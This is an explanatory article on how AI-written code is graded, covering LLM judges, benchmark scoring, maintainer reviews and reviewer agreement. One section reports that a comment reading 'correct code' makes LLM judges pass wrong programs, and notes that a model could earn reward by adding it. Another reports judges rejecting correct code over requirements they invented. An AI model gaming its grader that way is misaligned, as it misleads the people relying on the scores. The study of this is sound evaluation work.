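- The partial score is the average of *m*ᵢ / *k*ᵢ.
- The strict score is the share of tasks in which *m*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ, so one violation counts as much as seven.
- The combined score is the share of tasks in which *m*ᵢ = *k*ᵢ and the judge also labels the program "completely correct".

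The strict score can be far below the partial score even when a model rarely breaks any single constraint. If a model meets each of seven constraints 93% of the time, independently, it meets all seven only 0.93⁷ ≈ 60% of the time. The third column below applies the same calculation to some of CIFE's partial scores.

| Model | Partial | Strict, if seven items were independent | Strict | Combined |
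|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 79% | 84.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 58% | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 53% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.4% | 26% | 39.3% | 15.2% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 8% | 17.7% | 5.5% |

The measured strict scores are all higher than the calculated ones, probably because violations tend to occur in the same task. A model that misunderstands a hard task may break several of its constraints at once. The number of constraints also varies by task, which raises the strict score a little compared with a fixed seven per task.

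The paper's abstract reports that strong models have over 90% partial adherence but only 39% to 66% strict adherence. The strict range excludes o3-mini and includes models with partial scores of 82% to 84%. The six models with partial scores above 90% had strict scores of 59% to 84%.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B are within two points of each other on the strict score but 17 points apart on the combined score. A program can follow every listed constraint and still get the main task wrong, so a grade based only on the constraints is incomplete.

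Partial scores are more useful when almost no program meets every requirement, because a strict score would then be close to zero for nearly every model.

### How small judging errors add up

The judge's mistakes compound in the same way. Suppose a judge is right about 95% of items, whether or not the program meets them, and its errors are independent. It will then mark all seven requirements as met for a fully correct program only about 70% of the time (0.95⁷). It will do the same for a program that violates exactly one requirement about 4% of the time, since it has to miss that violation and judge the other six correctly.

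Under strict scoring, the judge's scattered errors therefore mostly cause compliant programs to be rejected. To pass 95% of the compliant programs, the judge would need to grade about 99.3% of their items correctly. The partial score is less affected because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items partly cancel out.

*OpenComputer* (2026) shows the effect on 120 tasks in which an agent operates ordinary desktop software. An LLM judge agreed with people on 92.2% of checklist items but on only 95 of the 120 overall verdicts (79%). Hand-written checks of the software's final state agreed with people on 97.3% of items and 113 verdicts (94%). The judge worked from the agent's log and screenshots, where a mistake can be tiny, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two. Judging a short program is easier, but a five-point gap in agreement on items could still become a much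 larger gap in agreement on whole programs.

### One model in three roles

An objection to CIFE is that GPT-4o-mini did nearly everything. It chose the relevant categories, extracted the constraints already in each task, proposed new ones, helped filter them and then judged the programs. Any requirement it missed isn't on the list. If it misinterprets a requirement when writing it, it may well make the same mistake when judging.

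Gunnu and colleagues used human judgments to check both the constraints and the judge. Two professional developers rated a sample of the constraints from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.87 for asking only one thing, 4.92 for relevance and 4.82 for objectivity. The judge agreed with people on whether programs met the constraints nearly as well as the two developers agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.83 between the judge and people and 0.84 between the two developers.

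This is decent evidence that the judge usually read the listed constraints as a developer would, but the strict score could still contain errors. If the judge and developer each marked 90% of items as met, a kappa of 0.83 would mean they agreed on about 97% of items. If their disagreements were independent across constraints, they would still differ on at least one of seven constraints in about one program in five. The paper gives no sample size for the check, so the kappa is also uncertain.

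The agreement figures also don't show whether the judge was equally accurate for every model. OpenAI made both the judge and the two models with the highest strict scores, o3-mini and GPT-4o. Those two may have been the best models in the group, but ruling out bias towards OpenAI's models would require agreement figures for each model.

GPT-4o-mini did badly as a judge in a harder setting. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with human experts on attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers. GPT-4o-mini was right on 63% of items, against 48% for random guessing. The more expensive o3-mini, which had a mixed record at detecting invalid library calls, was right on 83%. The attempts were whole code repositories, so the 63% doesn't carry over to CIFE's much shorter programs. It does suggest that anyone using GPT-4o-mini to judge a large codebase should recheck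 its accuracy first.

### Weights and prerequisites

CIFE counts every constraint equally, so forgetting to hash a password lowers the score as much as rounding to the wrong decimal place. PaperBench weights its requirements. In PaperBench, agents reproduce 20 papers from scratch and are graded on checklists with 8,316 items, which the researchers wrote with the papers' original authors.

Each checklist is a tree. The root might be "the paper's main contributions have been reproduced", with a branch for each contribution and more specific requirements below that. The judge passes or fails only the items at the ends of the branches. Each parent then gets the weighted average of its children's scores, up to the root. If a branch has two children with weights 3 and 1, passing only the first gives the branch 75%. An item's effect on the final score depends on its own weight and the weight of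 every branch above it, so whoever arranges the tree is also deciding how much each requirement counts.

The items come in three types, and the judge sees different evidence for each:

| Item | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to implement this correctly? | Source code |
| Execution | Did this part run? | Source code and the log of a fresh run |
| Result match | Did the run reproduce this result? | The log and output files, without the source code |

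Before grading, the researchers run each submission on a clean machine so that results the agent typed in by hand can't pass as results of the run. The three types of checklist item distinguish code that looks plausible, code that runs, and code that produces the right result. With the same agent set-up, o1 scored 43.4% when the judge graded only the code-development items and 24.4% on the full checklist. The two scores were only weakly correlated across papers (*r* = 0.48), so grading code by reading it is a poor substitute for running it, at least for work of this size.

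*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces DevAI, a benchmark of 55 tasks with 365 requirements, some of which list others as prerequisites. In one task, an agent must write a script that hides text in images, produce images at a specified resolution, and produce one that hides the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before, so an image can't earn credit if the script fails.

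Three people graded three agent systems, all built on GPT-4o, and then debated their differences until they reached a consensus:

| System | Requirements met | Requirements met, counting prerequisites | Tasks met in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 29.0% | 1 of 55 |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 28.7% | 1 of 55 |
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 6.6% | 0 of 55 |

The same human judgments of GPT-Pilot's programs give it a score of 45%, 29% or 2%, depending on how the checklist items are combined. A checklist score therefore means little unless the publisher also says how it combined them.

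### Judges that reject correct programs

Human agreement figures mix the two kinds of error together. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, separated them by giving judges a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithm problems with known bugs. Five models judged every program under three prompts:

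- The direct prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no.
- The second prompt also asked for a short explanation.
- The full prompt asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

Asking GPT-4o to explain its judgments mostly made it stricter. On MBPP, asking for an explanation cut its false acceptances from 19 to 0 but raised its false rejections from 184 to about 380. Asking for a fix as well raised false rejections to 451, or 87.9% of the correct programs. With both requests in the prompt, GPT-4o misjudged roughly 44% of all the MBPP programs, not much better than the 50% error rate of a judge that rejects everything.

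The other models reacted less strongly or less consistently. These are the shares of correct MBPP programs that each model rejected:

| Judge | Direct | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

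Some of these rejections may be fair, because Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, and MBPP's descriptions are often vague. But all three prompts used the same programs, so bad references can't explain why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many under the full prompt.

The order of the answers probably matters. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards, so the judge couldn't use the explanation to reach its verdict. Being asked to justify and repair any fault may have made the judge more likely to report one. So their results are weak evidence against letting a judge reason before it answers, as CIFE's format does.

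They had tried that order in an earlier study. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, tested two prompts that put the analysis first. One made the judge list the obligations in the task and check the code against each. The other made it describe the required behaviour and the actual behaviour separately, then compare the two. GPT-4o accepted these shares of the correct programs:

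| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 52.4% | 63.7% | 62.5% |
| List the obligations, then check each | 72.0% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| Describe both behaviours, then compare | 85.4% | 68.9% | 90.0% |

Listing the obligations first, which is similar to using a checklist, helped on two benchmarks and hurt on MBPP. This earlier study used only correct programs, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the table can't show whether the new prompts also led judges to accept more incorrect code.

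The exact rates aren't very stable either, though the direction of the error seems more dependable. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs in the first study and 73.8% in the second.

### What the judges objected to

In the 2026 study, the judges gave explanations for 4,190 false rejections, and four kinds of complaint accounted for 87.2% of them:

| Complaint about a correct program | Share |
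|---|---|
| The logic is wrong or a step is missing | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that isn't in the text | 14.1% |
| The program handles a boundary wrongly, such as using `<` for `<=` | 13.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the judge misread | 11.7% |

Complaints about style or speed were rare. The judges often claimed there was a logic error without giving an input on which the program would fail. For `summarise`, a judge might invent a requirement that the program treat `Ann@example.com` and `ann@example.com` as one customer. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) similarly found that hallucination was the most common cause of false rejections, at 33%. These hallucinations included criticising statements that weren't in the code and reporting requirements as missing when the program implemented them.

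A model's explanation can also contradict its verdict. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to compare explanations with verdicts. It found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own answers, and in 93% of them the verdict was no but the explanation supported the code. It found 147 in Gemini's answers, and in 88% of them the verdict was yes but the explanation described a fault.

A judge can correctly reject a program but misdiagnose the bug. When the judges correctly rejected buggy programs under the full prompt, their explanations matched the known symptom, such as a wrong output, more than 90% of the time. They identified the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. Missing logic was the easiest type to identify, with 81% of diagnoses correct. This is mildly encouraging for detecting skipped steps, but the figure excludes programs where the judge overlooked the missing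 step.

### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by treating the judge's proposed fix as something to test. If a judge rejects a program and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both on the benchmark's own tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the specification:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, since the fix changed nothing |
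| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, since the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice |

The five models' average false rejection rate fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rates rose slightly in most cases. GPT-4o's rose from 0% to 1.8% on HumanEval and from 5% to 7.5% on QuixBugs, where the tests are weaker.

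These are large gains, but much of the improvement may come from the benchmark's tests. A grader with a good test suite could run it on the original program and skip the judge's verdict. The filter would be most useful where no such suite exists, and there it would depend entirely on the tests that GPT-4o writes. Jin and Chen don't report how well the filter works with those tests alone.

Generated tests can repeat the judge's mistake. For example, the judge might reject a correct `summarise` for treating two spellings of Ann's address as different customers, and its fix might convert every address to lower case. If the test writer also assumes that both spellings belong to one customer, the original fails the test, the fix passes, and the filter keeps the false rejection.

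### How much better are newer judges?

Peng and colleagues tested 18 newer models as judges on 843 items about coding agents. People had labelled each item after reading the agent's full record of work, which averaged about 49,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Peng and colleagues also tested the judges on items about long research reports. The scores below are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of satisfied items that the judge accepts and the share of violated items that it rejects. A judge that accepts every item scores 50%.

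| Judge | Coding agents | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.3% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 51.6% |

The best judges performed almost as well as individual people, and later models may have surpassed them. Still, if GPT-5.4 accepted 89.4% of the items that a program satisfied, a program that satisfied all seven items would have all seven accepted only 46% of the time.

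In most of the errors that Peng and colleagues inspected, the judge either accepted partial evidence as proof of the whole requirement or added conditions that the item didn't contain. On coding items, GPT-5.4 tended to add conditions, while Gemini and Claude were more likely to overlook a missing step. Stronger models therefore still invent requirements, although they make fewer errors overall.

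The three models' errors overlapped by only about 21% on coding items. A vote among different models might therefore correct many of these errors, but the researchers tested only repeated votes by the same model. Three to five votes improved the score, and further votes added little because a model that misreads an item will usually misread it again.

Accuracy also depends on how many items the judge answers in one prompt. On coding records, all six judges in a follow-up test lost accuracy when they answered four or five items at once, often by ten points or more. On the research reports, which averaged about 7,000 tokens, grouping the items made little consistent difference. CIFE gives its judge the whole list in one prompt, while PaperBench asks about each item separately. CIFE's judge probably loses less accuracy than the judges did on coding records, because CIFE's programs are short.

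Telling the judge to be strict had no predictable effect on coding items. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These follow-up tests used a fifth of the items, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

### Comments that claim the code is right

A judge reads the comments as well as the code, and a comment can say anything. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 beginners' contest problems in each of five languages. They removed the comments, then added misleading ones or made other changes that left the program's behaviour alone. These are results for Python:

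| Comment added | GPT-4o accepts correct code | GPT-4o rejects wrong code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepts correct code | Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejects wrong code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% | 64.2% | 80.7% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 82.8% | 65.3% |
| A false description of the task | 60.5% | 82.5% | 48.7% | 85.5% |

A comment containing the words "correct code" made both judges more lenient towards good and bad programs. Claude's average accuracy rose slightly because it had been too harsh without the comment. But wrong programs passed more often, and a model trained on such a judge's verdicts could earn a higher reward by adding the comment without improving the code.

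Longer variable names also made judges more lenient in many cases, while unused functions made them more lenient in some cases and stricter in others. Asking the judge to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the bias. A grader can remove comments before judging, unless the task requires them, but not variable names.

All the judges in this study are old models. Moon and colleagues also didn't test comments that claim a particular step is done, such as "repeated orders already removed", which a judge might find in a placeholder function.

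*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) asked judges to choose the better of two answers, keeping the code the same while changing the judge's instructions. Cues that favoured one answer raised accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it otherwise. For a GPT-based judge choosing between unit tests, distracting material in the prompt cut accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. One of the smaller judges gave its verdict in the required format only about 44% of the time. Judging each requirement yes or no removes the choice between two answers, but cues elsewhere in the prompt could still affect the verdicts.

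### Judges that look things up or run code

A judge can also be an agent that gathers its own evidence. Zhuge and colleagues built one for DevAI, with modules that map a project's files, find the relevant ones and read them. They compared how often this agent and a plain LLM judge matched the human consensus. The second column shows how often a judge that always answered no would have matched it.

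| System graded | Always "no" | Plain judge | Agent judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 78% | 84% | 89% |
| GPT-Pilot | 55% | 65% | 84% |
| OpenHands | 57% | 60% | 90% |

On OpenHands, the plain judge was barely more accurate than answering "no" to every requirement. It judged that 11% of the requirements were met, while people judged that 43% were. Most of the agent judge's advantage came from finding and reading the right files. With only the module that decides whether a requirement is met, it agreed with people on 65% of OpenHands's requirements. Adding a map of the project raised agreement to 76%, reading files raised it to 82%, and locating the files for each requirement raised it to 90%. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts lowered agreement, because one mistake led to others.

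None of these modules runs the program, so this judge, like any other reader, can miss faults that show up only in execution. *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges that could interact with the environment did consistently better than judges that only read, on 155 tasks that included web searches and graphical interfaces. It isn't a study of code grading, but repository access helped the investigator agents in the SWE-bench Pro audit in a similar way.

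A judge that can run code could test `summarise` by writing a file with a repeated order, calling the function and comparing Ann's total with 30. This would check the second item more reliably than reading the code, and comments in the program could not change the total, but the judge would still have to think of including a repeated order.

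## Human reviewers and how far they agree

Many of the error rates above treat a person's verdict as the right answer. But people disagree about code too, partly because a reviewer may be answering any of three questions:

- Does the code do what the text asks?
- Is it good code, meaning readable, tidy and easy to change?
- Would you merge it, meaning accept it into the project?

These four versions of `summarise` all run, and the answers differ:

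| Program | Meets the text? | Good code? | Merge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with variables called `x1`, `x2` and `x3` | Yes | No | Probably not yet |
| Short and clear, but never removes repeated orders | No | Yes | No, if the reviewer notices |
| Correct and clear, but the company already has this function | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clear and returns the right totals, but uses `csv` because the company is dropping pandas | No | Yes | Yes |

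The merge question isn't just a stricter version of the first one, because a sensible reviewer could accept the program in the last row even though a grader following the text should fail it.

### Asking the maintainers

METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, whether they would merge AI-written patches. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

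The main comparison uses the 265 patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. METR assumed the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed.

One maintainer reviewed each patch on GitHub, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. They asked for an ordinary review with two exceptions. The maintainers had no continuous-integration tools, which normally run a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change, so the researchers told them the patches had passed automated tests. They also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient on the model-written patches.

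The maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches. When adjusted for this, the models' approval rates were still about 24 percentage points below their test scores on average.

### What the adjustment assumes

The adjustment divides each approval rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. The test scores stay the same, because all the human patches pass the tests.

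This adjustment is a special case of the correction for grader errors given near the start, *θ* = (*p* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*). Setting the false acceptance rate *a* to zero and the false rejection rate *r* to 32% gives *θ* = *p* / 0.68. The adjustment assumes that every human patch deserved approval, that the maintainers rejected good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never approved a bad patch. The second assumption could easily be wrong, because a maintainer who recognised an old patch from the project might have been more lenient with it. In that case, 68% would be too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

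Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Patches that passed the tests | 58% |
| Patches that the maintainers would merge | 23% |
| The same, divided by 68% | 33% |

The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. Dividing by 55% would shrink the gap to about 16 points, and dividing by 81% would widen it to about 30. METR doesn't include this uncertainty in its error estimates. There is clearly a gap, but 24 points is a rough estimate of its size.

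The gap also varied by project: 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its larger gap could come from worse patches or a stricter reviewer.

Some of the rejections of human patches were probably over small matters. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. Small matters don't explain the models' results, though. When METR counted patches rated above 80% as successes, the models' scores were again about half their test scores.

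### Why they rejected patches

For each rejection, the maintainers gave a main reason:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't fix the issue, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

A core functionality failure violates the task description. It is reasonable to count breaking other code as a violation too, since a user who reports one bug doesn't need to add that everything else should keep working. Poor code quality is a violation only if the description, or a rule it refers to, requires better. The 24 points therefore mix violations of the description with complaints about style, and they don't measure how often code that violates the description passes the tests.

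The difference affects comparisons between models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly rose, but on many issues the code went from failing the tests to failing review only on code quality. By this measure, the models improved a lot at doing what the issue describes but little at writing code that can go straight into the project. GPT-5 was also substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models, so its approval rate understates how often it met the task description.

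METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, and results for current models could be quite different. METR also found that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year, but the evidence was weak. The trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out GPT-5, which hadn't been the state of the art on the benchmark.

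### One in 27 and 59.4%

The maintainers also read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it examined.

Most of the conflict arises because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed. The stronger a model is, the larger the share of its failures that come from broken tasks. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks have tests that no honest solution passes. A weak model that solves 40% of the other 418 fails 333 tasks, and 25% of those are broken. A strong model that solves 90% of the other 418 fails 124, and 66% of those are broken. The solve rates are invented, but the example shows that a single benchmark can produce both a low figure and a high one.

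The two figures also measure different things. OpenAI counted flawed tasks, while METR counted actual patches that the tests rejected but a maintainer would accept. Both the tests and the maintainer could reject a patch that fixed the issue in an ugly way, and METR would then not count it as a false rejection.

Finally, 27 issues are very few. The patches came from a pilot and a later check and weren't a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

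The audits do weaken the maintainer study's assumption that the tests never reject a mergeable patch. Aggarwal and Hu's regrading suggested that the tests might reject about 11% of correct patches. If they also rejected 11% of the patches that maintainers would merge, the gap would fall from 24 points to about 20. So wrongly rejected patches could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

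### When tests and developers prefer different programs

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) compared test results with developers' opinions of the same programs. They asked three models, all now outdated, to build a student project that works out an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. Each model received the same 14 prompts in order and did the project three times. Seven of the nine programs didn't run as delivered, so the researchers repaired errors whose cause was obvious from the error message. They then ran seven tests and put one program from each model into an online survey.

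| Program in the survey | Tests passed, out of 7 | Developers who would choose to work with it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6 |

Only ten developers answered, so the split between Claude and DeepSeek means very little. Ten people choosing between two programs at random would split at least that unevenly about 75% of the time. The clearest result is that no developer chose GPT-4.1's program, although it passed twice as many tests as the one they chose most often. If all three programs were equally popular, the chance of a given program getting no votes would be less than 2%.

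Developers called the GPT-4.1 program chaotic and poorly documented, and pointed out that it had settings written directly into the code. The assignment had asked for production-ready code with easily adjustable settings, so at least the hard-coded settings violated the specification. None of the seven tests checked for this, and SonarQube, an automatic code-quality checker, had given all nine programs its top rating for security, reliability and maintainability.

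The tests weren't a perfect measure of the specification either. Two of the seven had no passing programs, partly because of their prompts. One prompt asked for a score "for each pair of species", and some programs compared a horse with itself, which the reference solution didn't do.

### FrontierCode

Maintainers can't read every patch that every new model writes. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gets round this by having maintainers write their standards down in advance. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the grading, which version 2.0 largely keeps:

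1. The maintainer lists the criteria for a task and gives each a weight.
2. The maintainer marks some criteria as *blockers*, faults that would stop a merge. The others concern matters such as style and readability.
3. The grader checks each criterion automatically.
4. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch gets the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.
5. The benchmark averages the scores over several runs.

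The automatic checks come in several kinds:

| What the grader checks | How |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | It runs tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match |
| Build and style | It runs the project's own commands, which must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
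| Scope | It limits which files and how many lines the patch may change |
| Code quality | A language model scores the patch against written instructions |

For `summarise`, a maintainer might give a weight of 5 to correct totals, 2 to leaving other files alone, 2 to clear names and 1 to type declarations, and make the first two blockers. A correct program without type declarations would score 90%. The program that counts repeated orders twice would fail a blocker and score zero, however tidy it was.

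Code that behaves correctly can also be rejected because of a blocker. In one task, the model had to add a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings, and use it wherever the program prints a message starting with `warning:`. For messages of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the same place. The output matched the approved version's. The maintainer made this a blocker because somebody might later change where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, and the other lines would still go to the old place. That is a good reason not to merge the patch, but a developer could fairly argue that the patch met the written requirements.

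Task writers check their criteria for false acceptances by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then for false rejections by writing a valid solution unlike the reference. They also write four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over other benchmarks, but describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate and in another as fewer misclassifications of both kinds.

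Version 2.0, from October 2026, has more blockers and puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, a criterion might require the agent to find the same bug in a second place that the prompt doesn't mention. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The best score is now 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses its own implementation, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each, so its scores may not match other runs.

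A model can score 49% by clearing every blocker on 55% of its attempts and earning 89% of the points on those, so a score of 49% doesn't mean that a maintainer would merge 49% of the patches.

Writing the criteria down makes the grade much more repeatable than a fresh review, though the items scored by a language model can still vary. The criteria themselves may not be right, because each set reflects the standards of the maintainer who wrote it, and another maintainer might choose different blockers. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, which suggests that having been merged isn't a very reliable standard either. Lu and colleagues don't report how often a second maintainer reading the same patches would agree with the rubric's verdict.

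### Agreement beyond chance

When two people do review the same programs, the simplest measure is how often they agree. It can be misleading if most programs pass. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 programs:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First reviewer fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

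They agree on 80 programs, which sounds good. But the second reviewer failed only 10 of the 20 programs that the first one failed.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₑ is how often the reviewers would agree if each passed 80% of the programs independently and at random. They would both pass a program 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both fail it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 68%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means the reviewers' agreement was a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect.

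Kappa depends on the mix of programs as well as on the reviewers. If each reviewer had passed 50 programs and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. A kappa from a set of mostly good programs is therefore hard to compare with one from an even mix.

The maintainer study can't provide a useful kappa, because each patch had one reviewer. Comparing the new verdicts on the 47 human patches with the old ones doesn't help, because every old verdict was "merge". Observed and chance agreement are therefore both 68%, and kappa is zero, as it would be for any approval rate below 100%. Measuring agreement this way would also need human patches that the projects had turned down. Those patches would show how often maintainers approve code they should reject, a rate that METR's adjustment sets to zero.

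A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two people who both overlook the missing `drop_duplicates` line agree perfectly.

### A review that others can check

A bare "pass" gives a second person nothing to check. A reviewer who wants to answer only the first of the three questions can do it like this:

1. List the requirements from the text before opening the code. Someone who starts with the code may take whatever steps it contains as the steps that the task required.
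2. Give each requirement its own verdict: met, violated or cannot tell.
3. Next to each verdict, cite the line of code or the run that supports it.
4. Have a second reader do the same without seeing the first set of verdicts. Where the two differ, they repeat the cited run or read the cited line together.

Here is a sheet for the `summarise` that runs but doesn't remove repeated orders. Ana and Ben stand for the two hashed addresses, as before:

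| Requirement | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the file with pandas | Met | `pd.read_csv(path)` supplies the table that the totals come from |
| Keep the first row for each order | Violated | With order 1 entered twice at 30, Ana's total is 60 |
| Hash each email | Met | The label on Ana's total equals the SHA-256 hash of her address |
| Return the total per email | Met | With no repeated orders, the totals are 50 and 30 |
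| Put the largest total first | Met | The same run returns Ben's 50 before Ana's 30 |

If the file contained two spellings of Ann's address, the reviewer could add a line asking whether both belong to the same customer, and mark it "cannot tell". Only the person who wrote the task can answer that question. "Cannot tell" can also mean that the reviewer had no way to run the code, which somebody else may be able to fix. So the sheet should give the reason for each "cannot tell".

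Allowing reviewers to answer "cannot tell" can change a published result a great deal. Wang, Pradel and Liu left 51 of their 77 inspected patches undecided, so the share of wrong patches could be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Forcing a verdict on those 51 would have produced a single figure based mostly on guesswork.

The two reviewers should keep a record of their original verdicts after they settle a dispute, because a kappa calculated from the settled verdicts shows only that the discussion ended in agreement.

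There is little direct evidence of how much such a procedure helps. Majdoub and colleagues' two annotators agreed closely after discussing a first batch of files, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the discussion. Neither METR nor Lu and colleagues compared reviewers who cited evidence with reviewers who didn't. The main reason to use the sheet is that it makes a wrong verdict easier to find, because anyone who doubts Ana's total can run the same file.

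The procedure also takes time, and tired reviewers may make more mistakes. In a METR study, maintainers reviewed patches in successive waves, often seeing a new patch for an issue they had already reviewed. The approval rate rose by 1.6 percentage points per wave, which could easily be due to chance. But the study was too small to rule out a fall of about 6 points per wave or a rise of about 9, and even a stable approval rate wouldn't show that the verdicts stayed accurate.

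Getting people to review at all can be harder. Szych and Schwerk limited their survey to three programs because they feared that more would put people off. The survey still asked for 42 ratings, 14 for each program. A post advertising it in a group for Python developers got over 50,000 views. In FrontierCode, people do the work in advance, when they write the tasks. The 150 tasks in its first version took over 6,000 hours to write, at more than 40 hours each, but a new model can then be graded without a maintainer reading its patches.
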